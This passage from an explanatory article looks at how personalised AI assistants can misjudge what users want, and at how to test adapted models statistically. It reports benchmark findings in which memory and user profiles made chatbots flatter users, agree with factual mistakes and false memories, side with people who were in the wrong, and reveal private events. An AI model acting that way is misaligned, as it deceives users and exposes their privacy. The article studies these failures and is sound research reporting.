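A platform that chose content to maximise viewing would raise p to 0.83, where the user watches twice as much as she wanted and gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when p is the only thing the platform can change. The platform would see viewing climb steadily until the user suddenly quit.

But viewing can also rise for a good reason. If p is 0 and better content raises q to 0.9, the user again views ten items, and her benefit is 10. Sessions are the same length in both cases, so the platform can't tell from session length whether it is helping her. The platform in this model aims to make its users happy, and it harms them only because it assumes their behaviour shows what they want.

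Kleinberg and colleagues don't test their theoretical model on users. The model also doesn't imply that impulsive viewing is always bad. If the videos that are hardest to stop watching are also the most enjoyable, some increase in p can leave the user better off.

Ana sets the alarm on reflection and presses snooze on impulse, but it isn't obvious that her reflective choice should always take priority. If she goes to bed at two, sleeping another 20 minutes may be wiser.

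### Why unreliable answers still help

Asking Ana what she wants doesn't fully solve the problem, because what people say is also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore applies to her answer unless the assistant assumes that people usually answer sincerely. Ana might say she wants to run because that sounds better than wanting to sleep. Answers also change with circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which question order affected how people described their own values.

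Even so, the assistant can learn something from an unreliable answer that it can't learn from Ana's mornings. Suppose that 90% of people who snooze out of habit say they want to get up, and that 30% of people who prefer to sleep say the same. If Ana says she wants to get up, the probability that her snoozing is a habit rises from 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. The 90% and 30% are assumptions, but her answer raises the probability as long as the first is higher than the second.

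Kleinberg and colleagues use direct questions in a similar way. If users view ten items and say they wanted five, the number of extra items, five, equals p/(1 − p), so p is about 0.83. If they say they wanted all ten, p is 0. Platforms have far fewer survey answers than records of behaviour, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out where more viewing goes with more satisfaction, so that the platform could rely on behaviour in those cases. The platform shouldn't simply minimise unwanted viewing, because that measure would be zero for a user who never opens the app.

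### Chatbots that overuse what they know

A chatbot with information about the user in its prompt can also fit her past behaviour too closely. It may bring up her hobbies when she asks about something else, or agree with her mistakes when she would rather know the truth.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 1,700 questions based on the long conversation histories of 20 people. Some questions have nothing to do with the user's interests, and others are designed to look related when they aren't. Another group tries to get the chatbot to agree with a factual mistake, a one-sided moral claim or a false memory. The rest check whether the chatbot gives nearly the same answer to different questions about one interest.

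Hu and colleagues tested six language models without memory and with four memory systems. Memory lowered the overall score by 26% to 61%. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini; higher scores are better. The MemU system organises and summarises what it stores.

| Test | No memory | Simple retrieval | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 99.9 | 77.6 | 38.0 |
| Bait questions | 99.6 | 59.0 | 37.4 |
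| Variety of answers | 71.9 | 63.3 | 54.0 |
| Factual mistakes | 81.0 | 38.6 | 37.8 |
| One-sided moral claims | 83.4 | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| False memories | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.3 |

The first two rows overstate the harm from memory, because a chatbot that knows nothing about the user can hardly bring up irrelevant details about her. The results on factual mistakes are more informative, since a chatbot can agree with a mistake whether or not it has a memory. With simple retrieval, Gemini 2.5 Flash also became more agreeable, though less so, and its score on factual mistakes fell from 88.6 to 61.6. Both models are now old.

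A system with poor recall can still overuse memories. On a separate test of recall with GPT-4o-mini, Mem0 scored 6 out of 100 and simple retrieval scored 49, yet Mem0 also did worse than simple retrieval on OP-Bench. Hu and colleagues found that memory systems retrieved memories even when none were relevant. The models then gave each word of memory more than twice as much attention as each word of the question.

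### Narrower and more flattering answers

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 13 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote user profiles covering ten traits, such as age, profession, health and preferences, along with past conversations for each user. Every model then answered with no personal information, with the profile, with retrieved conversations, or with both.

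Language models scored the answers for irrelevant personal details and for flattery. To measure whether answers became narrower, Wang and colleagues collected all the options that the models suggested for 100 requests for advice. They marked which options would be useful to each of 50 fictional users, then counted how many of these each answer included. Averaged over the 13 models, the scores out of 100 were:

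| Measure | No personal information | Profile | Retrieved conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant details | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Including useful options | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Avoiding flattery | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

The profile caused most of the harm, perhaps because it was in every prompt, while the system retrieved past conversations only when they seemed necessary. Factual accuracy suffered much less, with a profile lowering it by at most 4.3% on questions about arithmetic, common sense and general knowledge.

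Not all of these changes are harmful. The flattery score measures how far an answer moves from the impersonal answer towards the user's preferences, and someone asking for a recommendation may want that shift. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of the answers reversed too. Leaving out some useful options may also make an answer easier to use. People's ratings of the answers' usefulness did not fall in proportion to the scores.

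Questions about who was at fault in a dispute give clearer evidence of harm. Wang and colleagues took these from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users judge it. Without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with people who were clearly in the wrong 67.5% of the time, and adding a profile increased this by 19.5%. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of real users by Jain and colleagues, which found that context from earlier interactions made models more sycophantic. Someone who asks whether she treated a friend badly presumably wants an honest answer, even though she may enjoy a flattering one more.

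### Holding back and speaking up

PersonaMem-v3 includes three tests of restraint. A chatbot has to answer a general question without adding personal details, help someone without mentioning a private event such as a divorce, and leave out information that would be awkward to mention or that the user has asked it not to use.

Jiang and colleagues found that replacing the user's full history with a memory the model wrote itself lowered GPT-5.5's average score on the three tests from 75.4 to 71.0, but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 57.0 to 69.9. On the private-event test, Gemini revealed private information in 36.6% of its answers with the full history and 6.5% with the memory.

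Both models also showed more restraint with the memory written by GPT-5.5 than with the one written by Gemini. Adding 40 posts about sensitive events to the prompt lowered GPT-5.5's score by 2.5 points and Gemini's by 5.5, while adding 40 ordinary posts made almost no difference.

But an assistant that always holds back will sometimes fail its user too. In another test, the user's records suggest that she is about to make a mistake. For example, she asks about a train to Newark when her calendar shows a flight from JFK airport. The assistant should warn her if the danger is real and otherwise stay silent. None of the eight systems scored above 12.5%. An assistant that notices Ana snoozing on the morning of a flight would need to make the same judgement.

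### Five days of personal advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined how personalised chatbots affect their users. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to a chatbot about relationships. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that had no personal information, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that received a description of them based on a long questionnaire.

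Most of the changes over the five days were similar in all three groups. People felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, and described their conversations as more intimate. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to repeated use. But all three groups used a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from the different daily topics or from answering the same survey questions every day.

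After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice than people in the unpersonalised group, by about 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations. The chatbot had no memories of people in the memory group yet, so memories can't explain the difference there, but its instructions on how to personalise answers may have changed how it talked. The difference shrank over the following days, especially in the questionnaire group.

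People in the memory group may also have revealed more about themselves. The number of personal details in their messages grew by about 0.25 per session, compared with 0.16 in the unpersonalised group. Yet they didn't rate their conversations as more intimate, so they may not have noticed. They also accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions in a final task. Both findings come from exploratory analyses that didn't correct for the large number of comparisons, and the difference in the average number of details narrowly missed statistical significance.

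Other results count against the idea that personalisation makes people more dependent on a chatbot. Compared with the unpersonalised group, the personalised groups didn't feel closer to it, accept more impossible suggestions or regret more of what they had shared. They also ended the study less convinced that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable. People in the unpersonalised and memory groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those in the questionnaire group mostly did not.

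The study is therefore reassuring about attachment over five days, but less so about privacy. It provides little evidence about conflicts between users' behaviour and their goals. The chatbots used only what people had told them and were instructed not to guess anything more, whereas Ana's assistant guesses what she wants from what she does. After a pilot, the researchers also told every version not to heighten the emotions in a conversation, an instruction that a company trying to increase use might leave out. The study didn't measure whether anyone's relationships improved.

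### Asking, showing and leaving out

An assistant can often detect that a user's behaviour conflicts with a goal she has set. For example, Ana keeps setting her alarm for 6:30 but getting up at 6:50. The assistant could ask whether she wants a later alarm, help getting up or no change, and leave the alarm at 6:30 until she answers. It should ask in the evening, because at 6:30 she is likely to choose more sleep. If she wants help getting up, the measure of success is when she gets up, not how well the assistant predicts it.

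Ana should also be able to see and correct what the assistant has learned. Jiang and colleagues point out that a memory written in plain text makes this easy. The memory should record what Ana did, such as "Ana set the alarm for 6:30 and got up at 6:50 on 16 of 20 mornings", so that she can add the reason herself. "Ana prefers to get up at 6:50" would present a guess as a fact. Akbulut and colleagues similarly recommend letting people find and remove personal information they have shared. A model with retrained weights has no text entries to edit, so Ana could only delete the adaptation or repeat it with different examples.

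Corrections help only if the model follows them. PersonaMem-v3 tested eight systems, which scored between 60 and 83 on the test that includes explicit requests to leave something out. Deleting the information before it reaches the prompt is safer than telling the model to ignore it.

The assistant can also check whether a memory is relevant before using it. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories after retrieval. Some improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20% but lowered scores on the separate recall test by up to 8.5%. The methods that left recall intact improved OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%. Similarity to the question is a poor filter by itself, because bait questions are designed to be similar to the memories retrieved for them.

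Wang and colleagues instead told models to consider before answering whether the personal information was necessary. This removed most irrelevant details. With both kinds of personal information in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding such details rose from 15.6 to 91.0, but its score for including useful options rose only from 30.6 to 38.9. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for avoiding flattery rose from 14.9 to 34.0, still far below the 99.8 it reached without personal information.

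Relevance checks work less well against flattery and narrow answers, probably because the information that leads to them is often relevant to the question. Ana's snoozing is relevant to her alarm, so it would pass such a check, and the assistant would still have to find out why she snoozes.

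## Testing whether adaptation helped or harmed

Before Ana's assistant starts using her adapted model, it should compare that model with the shared one. A sensible order is:

1. Set aside the user's most recent examples and adapt the model only to earlier ones.
2. Run both models on the recent examples and compare their answers one by one.
3. Run both models on a fixed set of other people's inputs and a fixed set of out-of-scope inputs.
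4. If the user has stated a goal, measure her progress towards it with adaptation on and off.
5. Accept the adapted model, reject it or keep testing.

### The user's later inputs

Ana's assistant could adapt to the five phrases from her first evening, then test itself on 20 requests from the following weeks. A random split would make the test too easy, because it would put recordings from the same day in both the adaptation and test sets.

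Each test request needs a correct label. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes how Apple tests models on its customers' devices. It warns that users' corrections are a skewed source of labels, because they cover only the errors that users notice and fix. The assistant could instead ask Ana each evening about a random sample of the day's requests. It has to ask what she wanted, because her reaction at the time shows only whether the model in use was right.

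The test should cover everything the user will receive, including any memory. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 people paste questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, and put the same questions to the underlying models with no user history. When asked to recommend companies, the models without history named Tesla 93% of the time, and the personal accounts 35%. Other settings in the apps may explain some of the difference, but a test of the bare model would have missed it either way. The assistant should also test the exact weights it will install, since retraining with another random seed can turn a gain into a loss.

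A weak baseline can make adaptation look useful when it isn't. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) tested a recommender based on written user profiles. The recommender scored 0.542 at placing the user's chosen item above 99 others, slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, but ranking items by popularity, which uses no personal information, scored 0.697.

### What 20 requests can show

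Suppose the shared model gets 12 of Ana's 20 requests right and the adapted model gets 15:

| | Adapted model right | Adapted model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model right | 10 | 2 |
| Shared model wrong | 5 | 3 |

The adapted model is 15 percentage points more accurate on these requests. But the models disagree on only seven of them, and the adapted model is right on five of those seven. The usual test for such a comparison, McNemar's test, uses only the disagreements, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains. If neither model is better, each disagreement is like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as five to two, in either direction, is

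p = 2 × (21 + 7 + 1)/2⁷ = 0.45

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get five, six or seven heads in seven tosses. Luck alone would produce a result this uneven nearly half the time.

Researchers often require a p-value below 0.05. Five disagreements that all favour the same model give 0.063, so a test of Ana's assistant would need at least six, which give 0.031 if they all favour the same model. With seven disagreements, a six-to-one split gives 0.125, which is still above the threshold.

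A large p-value doesn't show that the models are equally good. At this rate of disagreement, a 95% confidence interval runs from the adapted model being about 15 points worse to 32 points better. If it really were 15 points better, a test on 20 requests would give p below 0.05 only about one time in ten. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 120 requests, far more than most people would label for one command. The requests would also have to be reasonably varied, because testing "lock everything" 20 times adds little to testing it once.

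With so few examples, approximate formulas can make the result look more certain than it is. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that, on small test sets, the usual confidence intervals for paired comparisons contain the true difference less often than they should, and it recommends a Bayesian method instead. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, switches to the exact calculation above when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

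### Other people's inputs and out-of-scope inputs

Harm to other people is easier to measure, because the manufacturer can supply thousands of labelled inputs. Suppose a device has 2,000 requests from other people, and exactly one of the two models is right on 5% of them. If the models are about equally accurate, the standard error of the difference between them is roughly

√(0.05/2,000) = 0.005

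or half a percentage point. For Ana's 20 requests, with disagreements on 35%, it is √(0.35/20), or about 13 points.

The fixed set should include the original commands, since adaptation can make a model worse at them. For out-of-scope inputs, the device should set its rejection threshold before counting how many each model wrongly accepts.

The manufacturer should also decide in advance how much harm is acceptable. It might reject any adapted model whose accuracy on other people's requests falls by more than one point. If only Ana uses the copy, the limit could be looser, but the copy still has to ignore her housemates' conversations and the television. Designers who keep changing their method until it passes will gradually fit it to the fixed test set too, so they need a second set for a final check.

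### A trial on one person

None of these tests measures progress towards a goal, such as Ana's aim of running before work. Suppose her assistant learns from her mornings when to turn on the bedroom heating and lights. To test whether this helps, she could switch the feature on and off at random and compare how often she runs with and without it. If she only compared the weeks before and after she first turned it on, changes in the weather or her job could also explain any difference.

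Medical researchers call this an N-of-1 trial. Such trials typically switch treatments several times in random order, measure the outcome repeatedly and hide from the participant which treatment is in use (*Causal inference for N-of-1 trials*, 2024). The ISTOP study, for example, randomised people's exposure to a chosen trigger over six weeks, with each condition lasting one week (*Instrumental Variable Approach to Estimating Individual Causal Effects in N-of-1 Trials*, 2023).

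Ana could divide her trial into pairs of weeks and toss a coin to decide which week of each pair has adaptation on. If adaptation makes no difference, each pair is equally likely to favour either setting, ignoring ties. The calculation is the same as for the 20 requests, so she would need at least six pairs, or 12 weeks, to get p below 0.05, and with only six pairs, all of them would have to favour the same setting. Switching every day would give more comparisons in less time, but it would make carry-over worse.

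Carry-over means that the effect of one period continues into the next. Suppose Ana normally runs once a week. Adaptation adds two runs in a week when it is on, and the habit adds one more the week after:

Y(t) = 1 + 2A(t) + A(t − 1)

Here Y(t) is the number of runs in week t, and A(t) is 1 if adaptation is on that week and 0 if it is off. In Ana's design, an off week is more likely than an on week to come right after an on week, so the habit adds more runs to the off weeks. Over a long trial, the average difference between on and off weeks would be 1.5 runs. If she left adaptation on permanently, she would run four times a week instead of once, a gain of three runs, so the trial's estimate would be only half the benefit.

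The standard remedy is a washout period, in which the old effect fades before the next period starts. A washout week before each test week would raise the measured difference to two runs but double the length of the trial. *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology* (2024) describes a less time-consuming compromise, the analytic washout, which can give less weight to measurements taken soon after a switch. Neither method captures the third run, because Ana gets it only by using adaptation for more than one week in a row. Some effects, such as a learned skill, may never fade.

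The choice of analysis can also change the result. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) describes a trial of how sleep affects blood sugar. The trial had eight three-day periods, each starting with either a short night or a normal one, followed by two nights of recovery. The first analysis found that a short night raised blood sugar, with p = 0.023. After the researchers adjusted their statistical model, p was 0.66. The trial's two participants were also among its authors, and only one provided enough data to analyse.

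Ana should therefore decide before the trial what to count and how to analyse it. The assistant should keep the adapted model fixed throughout, so that she tests the same version in the last week as in the first. She will notice when the heating comes on, so she may also try harder in those weeks. A 12-week trial is a lot of work, which only an important goal would justify.

### Google's keyboard evaluation

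A gate can make the final decision automatically by deploying an adapted model only if it passes a test against the shared model. Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019) proposed one for Google's phone keyboard in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, where they worked with a model that predicts the next word.

Each phone sorted its stored typing by time and used the first 80% for training and the last 20% for testing. It measured the shared model's accuracy on the test data, fine-tuned a copy of the model on the training data, and measured the copy's accuracy on the same test data. The phone then sent Google the change in accuracy, while the text stayed on the phone.

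Under the best settings, average accuracy rose from 0.166 to 0.190, and 47% of users gained at least 0.02. Another combination of settings lowered average accuracy by 0.019. The best settings also depended on the measure. With a larger batch size, a high learning rate produced a smaller average gain than a low one (0.015 versus 0.018), but more users gained at least 0.02 (39% versus 29%).

Wang, Mathews and colleagues plotted how the changes varied between users but gave no figure for the share of users who lost accuracy. They left live use of the personal models for later work. Their results show that personalisation improved predictions of text people had already typed, but not whether it helped anyone type faster or whether a gate would have picked the right users.

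### Later live tests

Google tested a different form of keyboard personalisation by randomly assigning live users to personalised or ordinary keyboards (Sivek and Riley, 2022, *Spatial model personalization in Gboard*). The personalised keyboard adjusted the expected position of each key to match where the user tended to touch. The phone kept the user's latest 800 touches and grouped neighbouring keys into seven regions so that rarely used keys could share data.

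Personalisation raised typing speed by 0.2% to 0.6%, depending on the language. In most languages, it also reduced the share of words that people changed after typing them, by up to 1.9%. But Sivek and Riley had also changed the model's setting for how far touches spread around each key, so they ran another test with that setting tuned and personalisation off. In British English, tuning alone raised speed by 0.57%, slightly more than the 0.51% with personalisation, although personalisation reduced corrections more. In German, tuning alone raised speed by only 0.12%, compared with 0.57% with personalisation. The best personalised version did better than the best unpersonalised one in every language tested except Indian English.

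Offline improvements can be a poor guide to the size of live ones. Paulik and colleagues tuned the settings of an algorithm that personalises the news in Apple's Stocks app. One round of tuning reduced the algorithm's prediction loss by 86%. In a live test, daily article views rose by 1.98%, but time spent did not change significantly. Another round, which defined reading an article differently, reduced the loss by only 23%, yet article views rose by 1.87% and time spent rose by 0.90%, though users don't necessarily want to spend more time in an app.

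Offline and live results agreed more closely in *On-Device Emoji Classifier Trained with GPT-based Data Augmentation for a Mobile Keyboard* (2024), which tested emoji suggestions on Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard. Giving more weight to a user's favourite emojis improved offline predictions and led live users to insert more emojis.

Keyboard developers still run large live tests. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) reports one with 3.5 million devices in each group, but that test compared versions of a shared model. The published results of these tests are averages, and none of them evaluates a gate that decides separately for each user.

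### Counting the users who lose

Average accuracy can rise even when most users lose accuracy, if a few gain a lot. *New Metrics to Evaluate the Performance and Fairness of Personalized Federated Learning* (Divi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with nine imaginary users. The method with the highest average accuracy raises it from 76.8% to 79.3%, but two users gain 25 and 23 points while the other seven lose between 1 and 8. Divi and colleagues recommend reporting the percentage of users who improve, the typical gain among those who improve, and the typical loss among those who don't. Of the 12 earlier methods they reviewed, only one had published results for individual users.

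The effect of adaptation can vary widely between real users. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o decide whether phone apps should get access to data such as location and contacts. Each of 307 people wrote a short statement of their privacy preferences and made about 50 such decisions. Adding a person's statement to the prompt increased the model's agreement with that person by 4 points on average, but individual changes ranged from a gain of 55 points to a loss of 33.

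Agreement was also an imperfect measure of what these people wanted. When GPT-4o's choice differed from theirs, they read its explanation, then preferred its choice 49% of the time and rejected it 42% of the time. The explanations may have persuaded some of them, so their first decisions weren't necessarily mistakes.

Small tests exaggerate how many users adaptation harms. Suppose adaptation makes the model 5 points more accurate for every user, and each user's test has 20 requests, with the original and adapted models disagreeing on about 35% of them. About 28% of users would still appear to lose accuracy by chance. A company should therefore report the share of users who appear worse off alongside an estimate of how many would appear worse off by chance.

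### From many users to one

Pooling many users' results reveals small average effects that no single user's test could detect. Suppose 1,000 users each test 20 requests, and the true effect of adaptation is a gain of 5 points for 800 of them and a loss of 10 points for the other 200. The average gain is 2 points, with a standard error of about half a point, which is enough to be confident that adaptation helps on average. But the average doesn't show which users are harmed.

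The company also has to decide whether to weight users or requests equally. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) adapted a language model to each of 100 people to predict how they would tag films. The gain was 12.0 points when every prediction counted equally and 2.7 points when every person did. The first figure gives more weight to heavy users, and the second is closer to what a typical person gained. The company should also test each user with a model adapted to someone else, to see how much of the gain depends on adapting to that particular user.

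Pooled results can help to interpret a single user's test. With the 800 and 200 users above, and disagreements on 35% of requests in both groups, the adapted model alone is right on 20% of requests for people it helps and 12.5% for people it harms. The shared model alone is right on 15% and 22.5%. Ana's five-to-two result is therefore

(0.20/0.125)⁵ × (0.15/0.225)² = 4.7

times as likely if adaptation helps her. Before her test, the chance that it helps her was 80%. Afterwards, it is about 95%. The same test gave a p-value of 0.45, because that calculation ignored the other users. The 95% is only as good as the company's estimate of how many people adaptation helps and by how much, and it applies only if Ana resembles the users in the study. Someone with a rare speech disorder might not.

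A gate can be useful without a statistically significant result. Suppose it installs the adapted model whenever that model gets more of the 20 requests right than the original. It would install the adapted model for about 460 of the 800 people who benefit and 34 of the 200 who are harmed. The average gain across all 1,000 people would still be about 2 points, but the number harmed would fall from 200 to 34. A gate that required p below 0.05 would install the adapted model for only about 2% of those who benefit.

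When to install the adapted model depends on how much harm an error could do. For music requests, the assistant could install it while testing continues, but for a command that unlocks the door, the assistant should keep the shared model until the evidence is strong. The adapted model may also use more storage or battery. *When Is Personalized Federated Learning Worth Its Deployment Cost?* (2026) warns that comparing accuracy alone can overstate the case for changing many layers.

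If the assistant keeps testing, it shouldn't run an ordinary significance test after every new request and stop at the first good result. *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials* (2023) notes that this repeated checking biases the test, and uses methods that stay valid however often someone checks the results. In a simple version, the assistant starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the adapted model is right and by 0.5 whenever only the shared model is right. If the adapted model is no better, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Ana's seven disagreements give a score of 1.9, so the assistant would keep testing. Being right in eight disagreements in a row would take the score past 20, which is enough to accept the adapted model.

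### When personal information makes predictions worse

Some of the clearest evidence that adaptation can improve average performance while harming some people comes from medical models that use patients' age, sex or race. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained two models for sleep apnoea, one with age and sex and one without. Including age and sex reduced the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

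These figures come from the training data, although Suriyakumar and colleagues say the same effects appeared in test data. The groups were small (123 women and 49 men), so the increases amount to only a few people. In four of six medical datasets, a standard model made significantly more errors for at least one group than a suitable alternative did, either a model without the personal information or the predictions the group would have received by reporting a different age, sex or other attribute. Suriyakumar and colleagues used a 10% significance level and tested many groups, so some of these findings may be due to chance.

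A model can harm a group because it is too simple. If it adds one fixed amount to a patient's risk for being young and another for being female, it can't represent a condition that is common in young men and older women but rare in young women. In an invented example, using personal information reduced total errors from 50 to 24, but all 24 were for young women, for whom the model without personal information had made none. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest giving a harmed group the model without personal information, or a separate model trained on that group alone.

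### The smallest gain of any group

Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, study a stricter measure than the average. The "benefit of personalisation", which they take from earlier work by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, is the smallest gain of any group:

γ = minₛ [C(h₀, s) − C(hₚ, s)]

Here C is the expected error for group s, h₀ is the model without personal information and hₚ is the model with it. Every group benefits if γ is positive, and at least one group is worse off if it is negative.

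Cornelis and colleagues ask how well any test could distinguish a γ of zero or less from a γ of at least ε. They average two error rates: how often the test claims a benefit that doesn't exist, and how often it misses one that does. Guessing gives 50%. For yes-or-no predictions, with d groups of m people each, they prove that in the worst case this average is at least

½ × [1 − √((1 + ε²)ᵐ − 1) / (2√d)]

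With 100 people, one attribute that splits them into two equal groups, and a gain of one percentage point (ε = 0.01), the formula gives a minimum error probability of 49%, so even the best possible test would do little better than guessing. Lowering that minimum to 25% would require about 11,000 people in each group, and even that wouldn't guarantee a reliable test.

The worst case is extreme because it assumes that exactly one of the two models is right about every person. In practice, two similar models usually agree. If they disagreed on only 5% of people, ε² in the formula would become ε²/0.05, but the bound for 100 people would still be 44%.

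Cornelis and colleagues applied this to hospital records, predicting whether patients would stay in intensive care for more than three days. They compared a model that used age and race with one that didn't:

| Group | Patients | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | +0.63 |
| White, 18 to 45 | 1,146 | +0.44 |
| Not white, over 45 | 3,052 | −0.26 |
| Not white, 18 to 45 | 696 | −2.16 |
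| Everyone | 13,337 | +0.26 |

The personalised model made about 35 fewer errors overall but 15 more among the 696 younger patients who weren't white. Cornelis and colleagues wanted to know whether every group gained at least 0.2 points. The bound for that test was above 40%, so they concluded that they couldn't answer this from the data and that a hospital would probably keep the model that didn't use age or race.

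That bound applies to detecting a tiny gain in every group, but a much larger loss in one group may be easier to detect. For example, if the two models had disagreed on only 35 of the 696 younger patients, with 25 results favouring the model without age and race and 10 favouring the other, the paired test would give p = 0.017. Correcting for testing four groups would raise this to about 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

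When the models predicted length of stay in days, predictions improved for every group, and the bound was below 5%. Cornelis and colleagues counted this as a benefit because the smallest estimated gain, 0.0021, was above their threshold of 0.002. But their rule doesn't account for sampling error in that estimate. A low bound means a reliable test might exist, but it doesn't show that this rule is reliable.

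### What carries over to single users

These results concern groups of people who share an attribute, and the models received that attribute as an input. Ana's model was instead fitted to her own examples, so we can't learn anything about her five phrases from a model that is too simple to combine age and sex correctly. But the warning about averages still applies to her.

The formula also applies if each user counts as a group and each of that user's test requests counts as a person, as long as the requests are independent. Suppose a company wants to show that all of its 1,024 users gain at least 5 points, and each user tests 20 requests. Even with disagreements on only 35% of requests, the bound is 49.7%, so the company can't realistically show from such data that adaptation benefits everyone.

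A company also shouldn't take the smallest observed gain at face value. If all 1,024 users really gained 5 points, at least one would probably still appear to lose more than 30 by chance. The company could instead estimate how many people lose and by how much, use a gate to protect most of them, and give every user an easy way back to the shared model.
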